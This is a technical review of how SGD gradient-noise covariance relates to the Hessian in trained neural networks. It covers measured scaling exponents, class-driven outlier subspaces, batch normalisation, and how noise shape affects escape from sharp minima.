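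λ² ≤ S ≤ κ_max λ.

Suppose S = cλ^γ for some constant c, with λ taking arbitrarily small values. For small enough λ, S would fall below λ² if γ were above 2 and rise above κ_max λ if γ were below 1, so γ must lie between 1 and 2.

Only the lower bound on γ needs the condition on negative eigenvalues. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) calls minima that satisfy this condition "regular". As noted earlier, the condition holds at almost any weights for a single ReLU layer under cross-entropy. It can fail under squared error on softmax outputs. In the two-class case, an example's curvature is proportional to ε²(1 − ε)(4 − 6ε), which is negative when ε exceeds two thirds, as it does for confidently misclassified examples.

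The stronger condition is that the power law continues to arbitrarily small eigenvalues. A real fit covers a finite range, from λ_min to λ_max, and over that range the two inequalities allow any γ between 1 − s and 2 + s, where

s = ln(κ_max/λ_max) / ln(λ_max/λ_min).

For instance, if the fitted eigenvalues span a factor of 10,000 and the most curved example has ten times the curvature of H's top direction, then s = 0.25, and γ can be anywhere from 0.75 to 2.25. This is why the toy examples with γ = 3 and γ = 0 satisfy both inequalities. The theorem therefore constrains measured exponents less than its statement suggests.

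### Measured exponents

Zhang and colleagues measured γ in one fully connected layer of MLPs and CNNs trained on 3, 6 or 10 classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean over four training runs. The numbers in parentheses are the exponents they calculated from the same networks' per-sample Hessians using the second-moment formula.

| Data and network | Loss | 3 classes | 6 classes | 10 classes |
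|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | squared error | 1.07 (1.14) | 1.01 (1.08) | 0.96 (1.03) |
| MNIST, MLP | cross-entropy | 1.22 (1.24) | 1.19 (1.19) | 1.14 (1.14) |
| MNIST, CNN | squared error | 0.99 (1.05) | 1.03 (1.06) | 0.98 (1.05) |
| MNIST, CNN | cross-entropy | 1.38 (1.33) | 1.33 (1.31) | 1.31 (1.29) |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | squared error | 1.12 (1.17) | 1.03 (1.08) | 1.00 (1.03) |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | cross-entropy | 1.27 (1.27) | 1.43 (1.43) | 1.51 (1.47) |
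| CIFAR-10, CNN | squared error | 1.04 (1.09) | 1.00 (1.01) | 1.01 (1.02) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | cross-entropy | 1.10 (1.11) | 1.08 (1.08) | 1.08 (1.08) |

Squared error gives exponents close to 1, and cross-entropy gives exponents from 1.08 to 1.51. The cross-entropy exponent is higher in every matched pair of rows, which is good evidence of a real difference between the two sets of runs. But the loss function explains only part of the variation, since the CIFAR-10 CNN with cross-entropy has lower exponents than the three-class CIFAR-10 MLP with squared error. Under cross-entropy, the exponent rises with the number of classes for the CIFAR-10 MLP but falls slightly for the other three networks.

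The runs differ in more than the listed factors. Most squared-error runs used 5,000 training images per class, while nearly all cross-entropy runs used 2,000. For the CIFAR-10 MLP with cross-entropy, the fit used 800 eigenvalues with three classes and 1,500 with six or ten, which could contribute to the rise from 1.27 to 1.43.

Three of the measured squared-error exponents are below the theoretical minimum of 1. The clearest case is the ten-class MNIST MLP, at 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. A finite range of eigenvalues permits a shortfall this small. The exponents from the second-moment formula are all above 1, and under squared error they exceed the measured ones in all twelve cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess to the gradient term that the formula drops. Restoring it moved the predicted exponent closer to the measured value in nine cases, left the gap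 unchanged in one, and widened it in two.

Because the fit uses hundreds of eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale, it gives a direction in the bulk as much weight as an outlier. A ten-class network has about nine outliers, so nearly all the points in a fit to 1,000 eigenvalues come from much flatter directions. The exponent γ therefore mostly describes how noise varies within the bulk. The few directions that receive the most noise could follow a different relation without changing the fitted slope much.

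### One exponent per layer

Zhang and colleagues also trained a deeper MLP on MNIST with cross-entropy to 100% training accuracy and fitted an exponent to each of its four weight matrices. All four fits were close to straight lines, with R² above 0.99. The exponent fell from about 1.39 in the matrix nearest the input to about 1.11 in the matrix nearest the output.

An example's predicted probabilities are the same whichever layer the Hessian covers, so differences in how well the network fits its examples can't explain this fall on their own. The size and direction of each layer's margin gradients must also contribute. The exponent therefore depends on the layer and the network, and is not determined by cross-entropy alone.

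When they joined the four matrices into one weight vector, the diagonal entries of C and H no longer followed a single line, so a joint exponent had no clear meaning. The entries probably depart from a single line because each layer has its own slope and because the Hessian couples the layers, so the joint eigenvectors mix weights from several of them. The theorem is also harder to apply, since the residual part of the Hessian reappears when several layers vary together, and per-sample Hessians may then have negative eigenvalues.

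The second-moment formula did better than the power law in the joint space, where C's diagonal entries remained roughly proportional to those of the average of h_p². The noise along different Hessian eigenvectors was also still less correlated than it would be with a randomly rotated C. These results support using the average of h_p² to describe the noise over several layers, and the power law as a convenient summary within one layer.

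### The suppression experiment

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two losses to a link between the size of each example's curvature and its direction. They tested this by editing per-sample Hessians and recomputing H and the average of h_p² from them.

For each of 200 examples, they first computed all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of h_p, then kept the largest eigenvalue and multiplied the others by 0.00001. Both matrices hardly changed, under either loss. In the CIFAR-10 MLP with cross-entropy, the largest eigenvalue alone supplied more than 80% of the second moment on average. The single-direction toy examples are therefore a reasonable model of these networks. A single dominant eigenvalue makes sense for cross-entropy, because an example that is hard to classify often has one main rival class. For example, with class probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, the Hessian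 of the loss with respect to the scores has two nonzero eigenvalues, the larger about 13 times the smaller.

If each example has one eigenvalue κ and one eigenvector u, the noise along a Hessian eigenvector v is proportional to the average of κ²(u·v)², and the curvature is the average of κ(u·v)². If κ is independent of u, both averages are proportional to the average of (u·v)², so γ = 1. If the eigenvectors of examples with large κ tend to point along the most curved directions, γ is above 1.

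Next, to remove the variation in κ, they selected the "stiff" examples, whose κ exceeded some fraction of the largest κ among the 200. They gave these examples the same average κ and divided the κ of the others by a thousand.

| Network | Original γ | Threshold, as a fraction of the largest κ | Stiff examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 MLP, cross-entropy | about 1.4 | 0.001 | 36 of 200 | Both matrices change a lot, γ falls to 1 |
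| MNIST MLP, cross-entropy | about 1.1 | 0.05 | 20 of 200 | Moderate change |
| MNIST MLP, squared error | about 1.05 | 0.05 | 33 of 200 | Slight change, relation stays linear |

Once all the remaining examples have the same κ, the average of h_p² equals κH, so γ must be 1 for any network and any loss. The fall to γ = 1 is therefore not evidence by itself, but how much the edit changes the matrices is informative. It changes them little under squared error and a lot under cross-entropy, so the variation in κ that it removed mattered mainly under cross-entropy.

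The comparison is imperfect because the thresholds differ. The stiff examples could differ in κ by up to a factor of 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 network, but only by up to a factor of 20 in the MNIST networks, and averaging κ over a wider range distorts the matrices more. The edit also nearly removed 164 of the 200 CIFAR-10 examples at the same step, so the change may partly reflect the missing examples. Still, κ varies by three orders of magnitude among examples the network classifies correctly, which is a good reason to expect a superlinear relation.

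### Why the off-diagonal entries should cancel

The second-moment formula doesn't imply that C and H share eigenvectors, as the 45-degree example shows. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for two different Hessian eigenvectors v and v′, the off-diagonal entry of C is proportional to the average of κ²(u·v)(u·v′) over the examples. If the products (u·v)(u·v′) have random signs, this average shrinks like 1/√N over N examples, so for 20,000 images the correlation between the noise along v and v′ should be at most about 0.007.

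The measured average was 0.066 for the CNN on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, more than nine times the predicted size but still well below what a randomly rotated C would give. The noise along different Hessian eigenvectors is therefore weakly correlated, and the cancellation argument doesn't explain the size of the correlation.

A likely reason is that the sum weights each example by κ², so a few examples with large κ can dominate it. An average correlation of 0.066 is about what 230 equally weighted random examples would give. In the suppression experiment, the stiff examples made up 10% to 18% of the sample, and κ varied a lot even among those, so an effective number of examples in the hundreds, out of 20,000, is plausible. Systematic correlations between examples of the same class could also contribute, and this measurement doesn't separate the two causes.

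The random-sign argument also omits an exact cancellation. Because v and v′ are eigenvectors of H, the average of κ(u·v)(u·v′) is zero. If κ were the same for every example, the off-diagonal entries of C would also be zero, without any assumption about signs.

The formal version of the argument also has a condition that is hard to meet: every pair's gradient difference must have a component of at least some minimum relative size along every eigenvector in the fit. If each example has a single curved direction u, then u must meet this requirement along all of them. With 1,500 eigenvectors, the components of u can't all exceed 1/√1500, or about 0.026, of its length, and an example whose u points exactly along one eigenvector fails the condition for all the others.

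### A shorter route under cross-entropy

For cross-entropy, γ above 1 also follows, without pairing or duality, from the two-class weights derived earlier, ε² for noise and ε(1 − ε) for curvature. If we ignore the ggᵀ term, the ratio of noise to curvature along any direction is the average of ε/(1 − ε), with each example weighted by the curvature it contributes there. The ratio rises with curvature if hard examples supply a larger share of the curvature in steeper directions.

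For example, suppose half the examples have ε = 0.1 and margin gradients along one axis, and the other half have ε = 0.01 and margin gradients of the same length along a perpendicular axis. The curvature along the two axes differs by a factor of 9.1 and the noise by a factor of 100, so γ = 2.09. This is slightly above Zhang and colleagues' upper bound, which applies to the average of h_p², not to C. If every example had the same ε, γ would be 1. If the hard examples lay along the flatter axis, γ would usually be below 1 and could be negative.

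The two routes are closely related. An example's curvature is κ = ε(1 − ε)‖d‖², where d is its margin gradient. When ε is small and margin gradients have similar lengths, the noise weight ε² is proportional to κ². The average of h_p² then has nearly the same shape as C, even if the matching argument is invalid. The close agreement between measured and calculated exponents under cross-entropy therefore supports the second-moment formula but is weak evidence for the duality.

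These weights may also explain why γ grew during training in the cross-entropy runs. As the network's scores grow, the relative differences in ε between examples widen. If all margins double, an example with ε = 0.1 drops to about 0.012, while one with ε = 0.01 drops to about 0.0001. Their ratio rises from 10 to about 120, so differences in κ account for more of the differences in curvature.

The exponent γ of about 1 for squared error on softmax outputs is surprising. By the weights calculated earlier, an example's noise again scales as the square of its curvature when ε is small, so the squared-error networks should also have γ above 1 if their hard examples lie along the steeper directions.

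One possible explanation is that the networks had not finished fitting. Their training accuracy is only known to be above 95%, so up to 1,000 of the 20,000 examples could still have been misclassified. Under squared error, an example's curvature along its margin gradient is greatest at ε ≈ 0.39, so borderline examples probably supplied most of the curvature. These examples would have similar κ values, which leads to γ near 1. The exponent in the cross-entropy runs was also closer to 1 earlier in training.

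Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the difference comes from how the two losses converge, but they do not identify the mechanism. Training both kinds of network to the same accuracy on the same data, and fitting the same number of eigenvalues for each, would show how much of the gap is due to the loss function and how much to the quality of the fit.

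## Class structure and the shared leading subspace

The exponent γ mostly describes the bulk and gives little information about the few outlier directions where curvature and noise are both largest. The class labels largely explain those directions. In a K-class classifier, subtracting the full gradient g from each class's average gradient gives vectors that span at most K − 1 dimensions. In some networks, the subspace they span is almost exactly the leading subspace of both C and H.

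### Splitting the noise by class

Let ḡ_c be the average gradient over the training examples of class c, and π_c that class's share of the training set. An example's gradient differs from g partly because its class average differs from g and partly because it differs from its class average. The cross terms between these two parts average to zero, so

C = (1/B) [ Σ_c π_c(ḡ_c − g)(ḡ_c − g)ᵀ + Σ_c π_c S_c ],

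where S_c is the covariance of the gradients within class c. The first sum is the between-class covariance and the second is the within-class covariance.

The between-class part is built from the K vectors ḡ_c − g. Since g is the weighted average of the ḡ_c, the weighted sum of these vectors is zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions.

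This limit follows from arithmetic and would hold for any division of the data into K groups. If we split 10,000 examples at random into ten equal groups, the between-group part would account for about 0.09% of the total variance and produce no outliers. Classes can produce outliers because examples with the same label tend to have gradients that point in similar directions. This can happen even when the within-class part has more total variance, as long as that variance is spread thinly over thousands of directions.

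### Why the Hessian has the same leading directions

A single example adds at most K − 1 curved directions to the Gauss–Newton matrix F, because raising all K scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. This limit doesn't explain why only about K − 1 eigenvalues are large, because 10,000 examples in ten classes could add up to 90,000 different directions.

Vardan Papyan gives an explanation in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, for cross-entropy and classes of equal size. For every example, he considers the gradient it would have under each possible label. F is the average outer product of these gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Papyan groups the gradients by true class and by substituted wrong label, which gives K(K − 1) group means, and then averages these into K class means. F splits accordingly:

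- The K class means produce the K largest eigenvalues.
- The differences between group means of the same class produce a "mini-bulk" of about K(K − 2) smaller ones.
- The scatter of examples around their group means produces the main bulk.

A fourth part, from the true labels, is negligible near convergence.

Papyan tested this by removing one component at a time and checking which eigenvalues disappeared. For VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights, removing F from H eliminated the outliers on MNIST, and removing the residual part shrank the bulk. In a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, removing the class-mean part of F eliminated its ten outliers. Removing any matrix that contains the ten leading directions would also eliminate them, but the result is still informative because the class means are computed using the labels, without reference to the eigenvectors.

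These class means are closely related to the ones that produce the gradient noise. If we weight an example's gradients under all K labels by the predicted probabilities, they sum to zero. The wrong-label gradients therefore add up to −q times the ordinary gradient, where q is the probability of the correct class. Liao and Kyrillidis use this to show that Papyan's class means point along q-weighted averages of the ordinary gradients. In a classifier that fits its data, q is close to 1 for every example, so Papyan's mean for class c is approximately −ḡ_c/ε_c, where ε_c is the average probability that the network gives to wrong labels in that class. The leading parts of the two matrices are then

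- (1/K) Σ_c ḡ_cḡ_cᵀ/ε_c for F, and
- (1/K) Σ_c (ḡ_c − g)(ḡ_c − g)ᵀ for BC.

This may also explain why some papers count K Hessian outliers and others K − 1. When the classes are the same size, the class averages ḡ_c sum to Kg. If g is much shorter than these averages, they nearly cancel and the Kth direction is weak. Otherwise, all K directions can stand out.

The between-class noise and the curvature have nearly the same span when g is small, but they weight the classes differently. Suppose three classes have average gradients (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so that g = 0, and their values of ε_c are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. The between-class noise is then proportional to diag(6, 2), and the curvature is proportional to [[525, −75], [−75, 125]]. Both matrices span the same plane, but their leading eigenvectors are 10 degrees apart. The eigenvectors would be aligned if the network fitted all three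 classes equally well.

### A classifier with known eigenvalues

Papyan also calculated the spectrum exactly for a linear classifier, for which H = F. The inputs in each class have unit normal noise around a centre at distance t along that class's own axis. Papyan assumes that the classifier assigns probability 1 − α to every example's correct class and divides α equally among the other classes. This assumption is artificial, because a real linear classifier's probabilities would vary with the noise in the input.

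The same assumptions also determine C, which Papyan's theorem doesn't cover. The table gives both matrices at batch size one for ten classes, 784 input dimensions, t = 10 and α = 0.01.

| Directions | Number | Curvature | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred class means | 9 | 0.112 | 0.00112 |
| Full gradient g | 1 | 0.112 | 0.000012 |
| Differences between wrong labels | 80 | 0.0133 | 0.000012 |
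| Other curved directions | 6,966 | 0.0022 | 0.000012 |

In this model, the class-average gradients are perpendicular and don't cancel, so H has ten outliers while C has nine. C's nine outlier directions all lie within the ten-dimensional leading subspace of H. Outside that subspace, C and H no longer match, because the 80 mini-bulk directions are six times as curved as the main bulk but have exactly the same noise variance. The nine noisiest directions hold only about 10% of the total noise variance, so even a perfect match there would not describe most of the noise.

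### Measurements in trained networks

Liao and Kyrillidis trained three networks with cross-entropy and plain SGD, without momentum, weight decay or a learning-rate schedule. They ran each setting four times on the same training images, starting from new random weights each time.

| Network | Data | Learning rate | Steps | Weights | Chance overlap at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 10,000 MNIST images | 0.01 | 5,000 | about 235,000 | 0.00004 |
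| Two-layer CNN | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.001 | 12,000 | about 31,000 | 0.0003 |
| Three-layer CNN with batch normalisation | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.001 | 6,000 | about 25,000 | 0.0004 |

The chance level is k/D, where D is the number of weights, because a random unit vector has on average a fraction k/D of its squared length inside any fixed k-dimensional subspace. This level is easy to exceed. If the leading directions of both matrices had to lie in the same 100-dimensional subspace for unrelated reasons, such as the architecture, the expected overlap would be 0.09 for k = 9. A randomly rotated C is an equally weak baseline because the rotation ranges over the whole weight space.

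In the first two networks, the near-perfect overlap between the top nine directions of C and H is well above both thresholds. The span of the centred class gradients also overlapped almost perfectly with the top nine directions of C throughout training in both networks. This is good evidence that the classes determine the shared subspace, at least in small networks with ten balanced or nearly balanced classes.

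It is less certain whether this holds at zero training error, because Liao and Kyrillidis do not report training accuracy or loss for any checkpoint. The two-layer CNN probably had not fitted its training images, since 12,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 without momentum is little training for CIFAR-10. The MLP may have come closer.

The match may survive further training, though there are also reasons to doubt it. Liao and Kyrillidis bound the mismatch between the spans of the q-weighted and plain class averages. Their bound is proportional to the within-class noise and to the variance of q, which they take to be at most 1/4. If every q is above 0.9, the variance is at most 0.0025, so the bound is a hundred times tighter.

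A fitted network's gradients may come mostly from a few hard examples. If 1% of a class's examples share the same gradient v and the others have none, the class average is 0.01v, and its squared length is about a hundredth of the within-class variance along v. When the hard examples share a gradient like this, the leading direction of C is still v. If their gradients point in different directions, the within-class part can add outliers that the class averages don't predict.

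### How fast the subspace can turn

The subspaces at two successive checkpoints can be almost identical just because the weights hardly moved. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore divide the change in the subspace, √(1 − overlap), by the distance the weights travelled. In the first two networks, nearly every value of k among 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 gave almost perfect overlap between checkpoints, but only k = 9 also gave a consistently small change per unit distance.

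They explain this stability with a bound for gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps and no minibatch noise. Under gradient flow, ḡ_c changes at the rate −H_c g, where H_c is the Hessian of the loss on class c, so ḡ_c − g changes at the rate (H − H_c)g. Only the part of this change that points out of the current span can turn the span, and it turns the span more if the centred class gradients are short. If P projects onto the span, and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are K − 1 of the centred class gradients, then

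‖dP/dt‖² ≤ (4/σ²) [ (K − 1)‖(I − P)Hg‖² + Σ_c ‖(I − P)H_c g‖² ],

where the sum runs over the same K − 1 classes. The proof drops a factor of 2 in one step, but it is too generous by the same factor in another, so the bound holds.

A second theorem shows that H has little effect outside the span if the bulk is small. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of H, and suppose no class Hessian has negative eigenvalues. If the largest curvature outside the span is 1% of λ₁, the theorem limits (I − P)H to 20% of λ₁. The limit for each class Hessian is ten times larger, or twice λ₁, which is too loose to be useful. But in measurements after the initial phase of training, only a small fraction of H and of each H_c remained outside the span, and σ was much larger than ‖(I − P)Hg‖ and ‖(I − P)H_c g‖.

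The bound assumes the gap between outliers and bulk but doesn't explain where it comes from. It applies to the span of the class gradients, whose match with the leading subspace of H has been measured but not proved. Liao and Kyrillidis list the origin of the gap and this match as open questions. The bound also leaves out minibatch noise, which is strongest in this same subspace.

Fitting the training data better doesn't necessarily make the subspace steadier. Under cross-entropy, H, g and σ all shrink roughly in proportion to ε, the probability on wrong labels. The bound on how fast the subspace changes therefore falls over time, but the bound on its change per unit distance stays about the same.

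### Batch normalisation

The three-layer CNN was the exception. Its class-gradient span overlapped the top nine directions of H by only about 0.6, though this is still more than 1,600 times the chance level. An overlap of 0.6 could mean that all nine directions are about 39 degrees off, or that five or six match well and the others don't. The cutoff at nine is also somewhat arbitrary, because this network's spectra had no gap. The subspace changed quickly per unit distance, although consecutive checkpoints overlapped almost perfectly.

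This network also has an extra layer and was trained for half as many steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalisation. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) isolated it by adding batch normalisation to networks that lacked it and removing it from networks that had it. They tested a ResNet-32 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Without batch normalisation, the Hessian outliers were much larger relative to the rest of the spectrum.

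In the ResNet-32, the second-moment matrix of the minibatch gradients behaved the same way. Without batch normalisation, almost 99% of its trace lay in the top few directions; with it, the share was much smaller. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the outlier subspace of this matrix contained 99% of the squared length of the outlier Hessian eigenvectors. The matrix is uncentred, so it includes ggᵀ as well as the noise covariance.

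Papyan attributes the Hessian outliers to products of the mean activity entering a layer, taken over all examples, and the mean error signal of each class. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean activity, so the outliers shrink towards the bulk.

In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion layer by layer. They approximate a layer's Hessian by the Kronecker product (all pairwise products of entries) of the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs and the Hessian with respect to the layer's outputs. ReLU activations are never negative, so their mean dominates and the input matrix is nearly rank one. The layer's Hessian therefore has only a few large eigenvalues, like the output Hessian. Wu and colleagues prove that the output Hessian has approximately rank K − 1, but only for a very wide two-layer network with random weights and random data. With batch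 normalisation, the input matrix is much further from rank one.

An experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues suggests that subtracting the mean is not the full explanation. They trained a ResNet-32 whose batch normalisation used the mean and variance of the whole dataset instead of the minibatch. This also subtracts the mean activity, but strong outliers remained. Using minibatch statistics therefore seems to matter too, and neither Papyan nor *Dissecting Hessian* accounts for that.

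Batch normalisation also complicates the definition of C. When it uses minibatch statistics, an example's gradient depends on the other examples in its batch, so the noise no longer splits exactly into between-class and within-class parts.

### Theorems for Gaussian clusters

The alignment theorems of Ben Arous and colleagues apply to data drawn from Gaussian clusters. In the simplest case there are K clusters, one per class, with linearly independent centres of length 1 and noise of variance 1/λ in every direction. A single-layer classifier trains with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. Each SGD step uses a new example, and the step size is at most of order 1/d, where d is the input dimension.

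If λ is large enough and the number of test examples is at least some constant times d, each class's block of both the Hessian and the gradient second-moment matrix lies in the span of the K cluster centres, up to an error of order 1/λ plus a term that further training makes small. If the centres are also perpendicular and the classes equally frequent, the top eigenvector of class c's diagonal block points approximately along the centre of cluster c in both matrices, so the matrices approximately share these individual eigenvectors as well as the subspace.

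These outliers differ from the K − 1 outliers of Liao and Kyrillidis. Each class block can have K of them, so the full matrix can have many more than K, which is consistent with Papyan's count of K outliers plus a mini-bulk.

Their second case shows that the number of outliers depends on the clusters and not only on the classes. It uses a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in two classes, arranged so that no linear classifier can separate them. If training succeeds, the second layer's blocks develop four outliers rather than K − 1 = 1. If SGD converges to a poor classifier that misses some clusters, fewer outliers appear. An image class with several distinct types of picture might similarly produce more than one outlier.

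The theorems don't describe a classifier that has memorised its training set, because they use test data, the weight penalty keeps the loss away from zero, and the proofs assume Gaussian noise that is equal in all directions.

*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2025) shows that the condition on λ is important. It gives exact formulas for the bulk and the outliers at any λ and any ratio of examples to dimensions. For a K-class linear classifier with all weights at zero and φ examples per dimension, a diagonal block of the Hessian has outliers only if λ exceeds K/√φ. The gradient matrix has two thresholds, one for its first outlier and a higher one for the other K − 1.

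With three classes and φ = 4, the Hessian threshold is 1.5, and the formulas give gradient thresholds of about 0.9 and 5.8. At λ = 3, the Hessian block therefore has three outliers while the gradient block has one. The two matrices can have different numbers of outliers even when they come from the same weights and data, at least before training.

### What a shared subspace fixes

If the top k eigenvectors of C and H span the same subspace, noise along any direction in it is uncorrelated with noise along any direction orthogonal to it. In the Hessian eigenbasis, C̃ is then block diagonal, with a k × k block for the outliers and another block for the remaining directions.

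Within the small block, the eigenvectors of C and H can still differ by any rotation, which takes 36 independent angles to describe in nine dimensions. If the network fits some classes better than others, the different class weights in F and C will usually rotate the eigenvectors, as in the three-class example.

The match is even weaker evidence about the bulk. The overlap at k = 9 can be near perfect whether bulk noise rises with curvature, stays flat as in the linear classifier, or is strongly correlated between Hessian eigenvectors. Evidence about the bulk has to come from measurements there, such as the exponent γ and the noise correlations between Hessian eigenvectors.

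## What the alignment does to training near a minimum

The argument that alignment matters for training combines three claims: gradient noise is aligned with curvature, aligned noise steers SGD towards flat minima, and networks at flat minima do better on new data. Each claim needs its own evidence, but papers often don't separate them. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, reports a positive correlation between noise covariance and Hessian in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It concludes that this can bias training towards flatter minima with better generalisation, but the correlation supports only the first claim.

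### The escape measure

The case that Zhu and colleagues make for the second claim starts with how fast noise raises the loss. Suppose SGD sits exactly at a minimum, where the full gradient is zero. One step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηξ, where ξ is the gradient noise, and raises the loss by ½η²ξᵀHξ. The average of this over ξ is ½η²tr(HC). The first few steps each add about the same amount, so after k steps the expected loss has risen by

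(kη²/2) tr(HC).

Zhu and colleagues derive the same result in continuous time, (t/2) tr(HC), where t = kη and C absorbs the remaining factor of η. They call the expected rise in loss the "escaping efficiency".

Suppose a minimum has 1,000 directions, one with curvature 1 and the rest flat, and the total noise variance is 1. If all the noise lies along the curved direction, tr(HC) is 1. If the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, its variance along the curved direction is 0.001, so tr(HC) is 0.001. The aligned noise raises the loss 1,000 times as fast, because 99.9% of the isotropic noise's variance lies in directions where the loss doesn't change.

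The formula holds only for short times, because the gradient pulls the weights back. For a quadratic loss, noise of variance c in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by (c/4)(1 − e^(−2λt)), which levels off at c/4 for any positive curvature. If the other 999 directions had a curvature of 0.001 instead of zero, the aligned noise would at first raise the loss about 500 times as fast, but the isotropic noise would eventually reach the same level. In a valley with no perfectly flat directions, alignment therefore changes how quickly the loss rises but not its final level.

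A large expected rise in loss allows an escape without making one likely. Zhu and colleagues link the two with Markov's inequality, which gives only an upper bound on the chance of escape: the probability that the loss rises by at least δ is at most the expected rise divided by δ.

Their main result is that aligned noise gives a larger tr(HC) than isotropic noise of the same total variance, by a factor that grows with the number of weights, D. The proof requires all but a few Hessian eigenvalues to be smaller than the largest one divided by D^d, for some d above ½. In their test network, D was 11,330 and the 140th eigenvalue was about 1% of the first, which gives d ≈ 0.49. The proof then guarantees a factor of only about 0.18 for noise exactly proportional to H, so it doesn't show any advantage. Their direct measurement is better evidence. During SGD training, tr(HC) was larger than it would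 have been for isotropic noise of equal variance.

### Replacing the noise

Zhu and colleagues also ran full-batch gradient descent with artificial noise of different shapes. In a toy problem with two weights, they started every run at a sharp minimum and counted how often it reached a flat one within 500 steps. In 100 runs, noise along only the most curved direction led to the flat minimum most often, and noise shaped like H or C did much better than isotropic noise.

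The main experiment used a small CNN and 1,200 images from Fashion-MNIST, 200 of them with random labels. Full-batch gradient descent brought the network to 100% training accuracy in 3,000 steps. Training then continued from those weights with different kinds of noise.

| Noise after step 3,000 | Left the sharp minimum? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD, batch size 20 | yes |
| Shaped like C, top 20 eigenvectors | yes |
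| Shaped like H, top 20 eigenvectors | yes |
| Only along the top eigenvector of H | yes |
| Isotropic, same total variance as SGD | no |
| Isotropic, tuned strength | no |
| Diagonal of C only | no |

The four methods that left the minimum reached flatter minima with higher test accuracy. The noise in the last row has the same variance as SGD noise for every weight but no correlations between weights. The two would therefore score the same on diagonal cosine as a measure of alignment, even though they had different effects.

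Two details weaken the comparison. A sixth of the labels were random, so the starting point had memorised wrong answers and any method that left it could gain test accuracy. Also, matching SGD's total variance requires scaling the Hessian-shaped noise by a factor that grows with tr(C) and shrinks with tr(H), but the factor printed in the appendix does the opposite. If the experiments used the printed factor, the total noise was not equal.

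Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with VGG11, which has 9.75 million weights, on SVHN and CIFAR-10. SGD again generalised better than gradient descent with no added noise, with isotropic noise or with diagonal noise. They left out Hessian-shaped noise because it required too much computation, so these runs show that the structure of SGD noise matters but don't test whether this is because the noise aligns with the Hessian.

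### If noise rises faster than curvature

The formula for the escape measure holds for any C, so a scaling exponent γ above 1 changes only the measure's value. At a fixed total variance, a higher γ moves noise from flatter directions to steeper ones. Suppose H has ten directions with curvature 1 and 1,000 with curvature 0.01, and the noise variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature to the power γ. The ten steep directions then have half of the total variance at γ = 1 and about 99% at γ = 2.

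| γ | tr(HC) at total variance 1 | Relative to isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 0.617 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 0.910 | 46 |

Going from proportional noise to the highest exponents that Zhang and colleagues measured would therefore make the loss initially rise about 1.8 times as fast here. Even this may be an overestimate, because those exponents mostly describe the bulk, not the outliers.

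Zhu and colleagues tested only the extremes, Hessian-shaped noise (γ = 1) and noise along a single eigenvector (the limit of very large γ). In the toy problem, runs with single-eigenvector noise escaped the minimum most often, as the measure predicts. A direct test would compare several values of γ, using noise with covariance proportional to H^γ and the same total variance. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues did this, so the effect of γ on escape appears to be untested.

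### Which interpolating minima SGD can stay at

Zhu and colleagues' calculation holds C fixed while the weights move. At an interpolating minimum C is zero, so the escape measure is also zero, and SGD that starts exactly there never leaves. Wu and colleagues studied small displacements from such a minimum, for squared error and a single output. The noise then grows with the loss, so each rise in the loss makes the noise at the next step stronger.

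Their argument takes three steps:

1. The expected loss after an SGD step is at least the part caused by noise, (η²/2) tr(HC), because the rest can't be negative.
2. If the alignment factor, which is 1 for C = (2L/B)G, is always at least μ₀, then tr(HC) is at least 2Lμ₀‖H‖²/B.
3. Each step therefore multiplies the expected loss by at least η²μ₀‖H‖²/B.

If this multiplier exceeds 1, the loss grows exponentially. SGD can therefore stay near the minimum only if

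‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀),

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With η = 0.1 and B = 64, the settings in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the limit is 80 for μ₀ = 1. It rises to about 250 for a factor of 0.1, as they measured for VGG-16, and to 800 for the ResNets' 0.01. Weak alignment therefore leaves SGD free to stay at much sharper minima.

At a minimum with twice the permitted norm, the expected loss grows at least fourfold per step, or about a millionfold in ten steps. Noise of a fixed size could raise the loss only linearly with time. The noise's direction also matters. If only one direction in 1,000 were curved, isotropic noise of the same total variance would allow about 32 times as much curvature.

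Wu and colleagues tested this by running gradient descent almost to convergence and then switching to SGD at the same learning rate. In 200 runs for each small model, SGD reached a high-loss region within about ten steps. When they found a minimum for the larger CIFAR-10 networks with a batch size of 64 and then switched to 4, the loss again grew exponentially. The limit on ‖H‖ held throughout training in the small networks. It was fairly close to the actual norm for VGG-16 and VGG-19, and closer with smaller batches.

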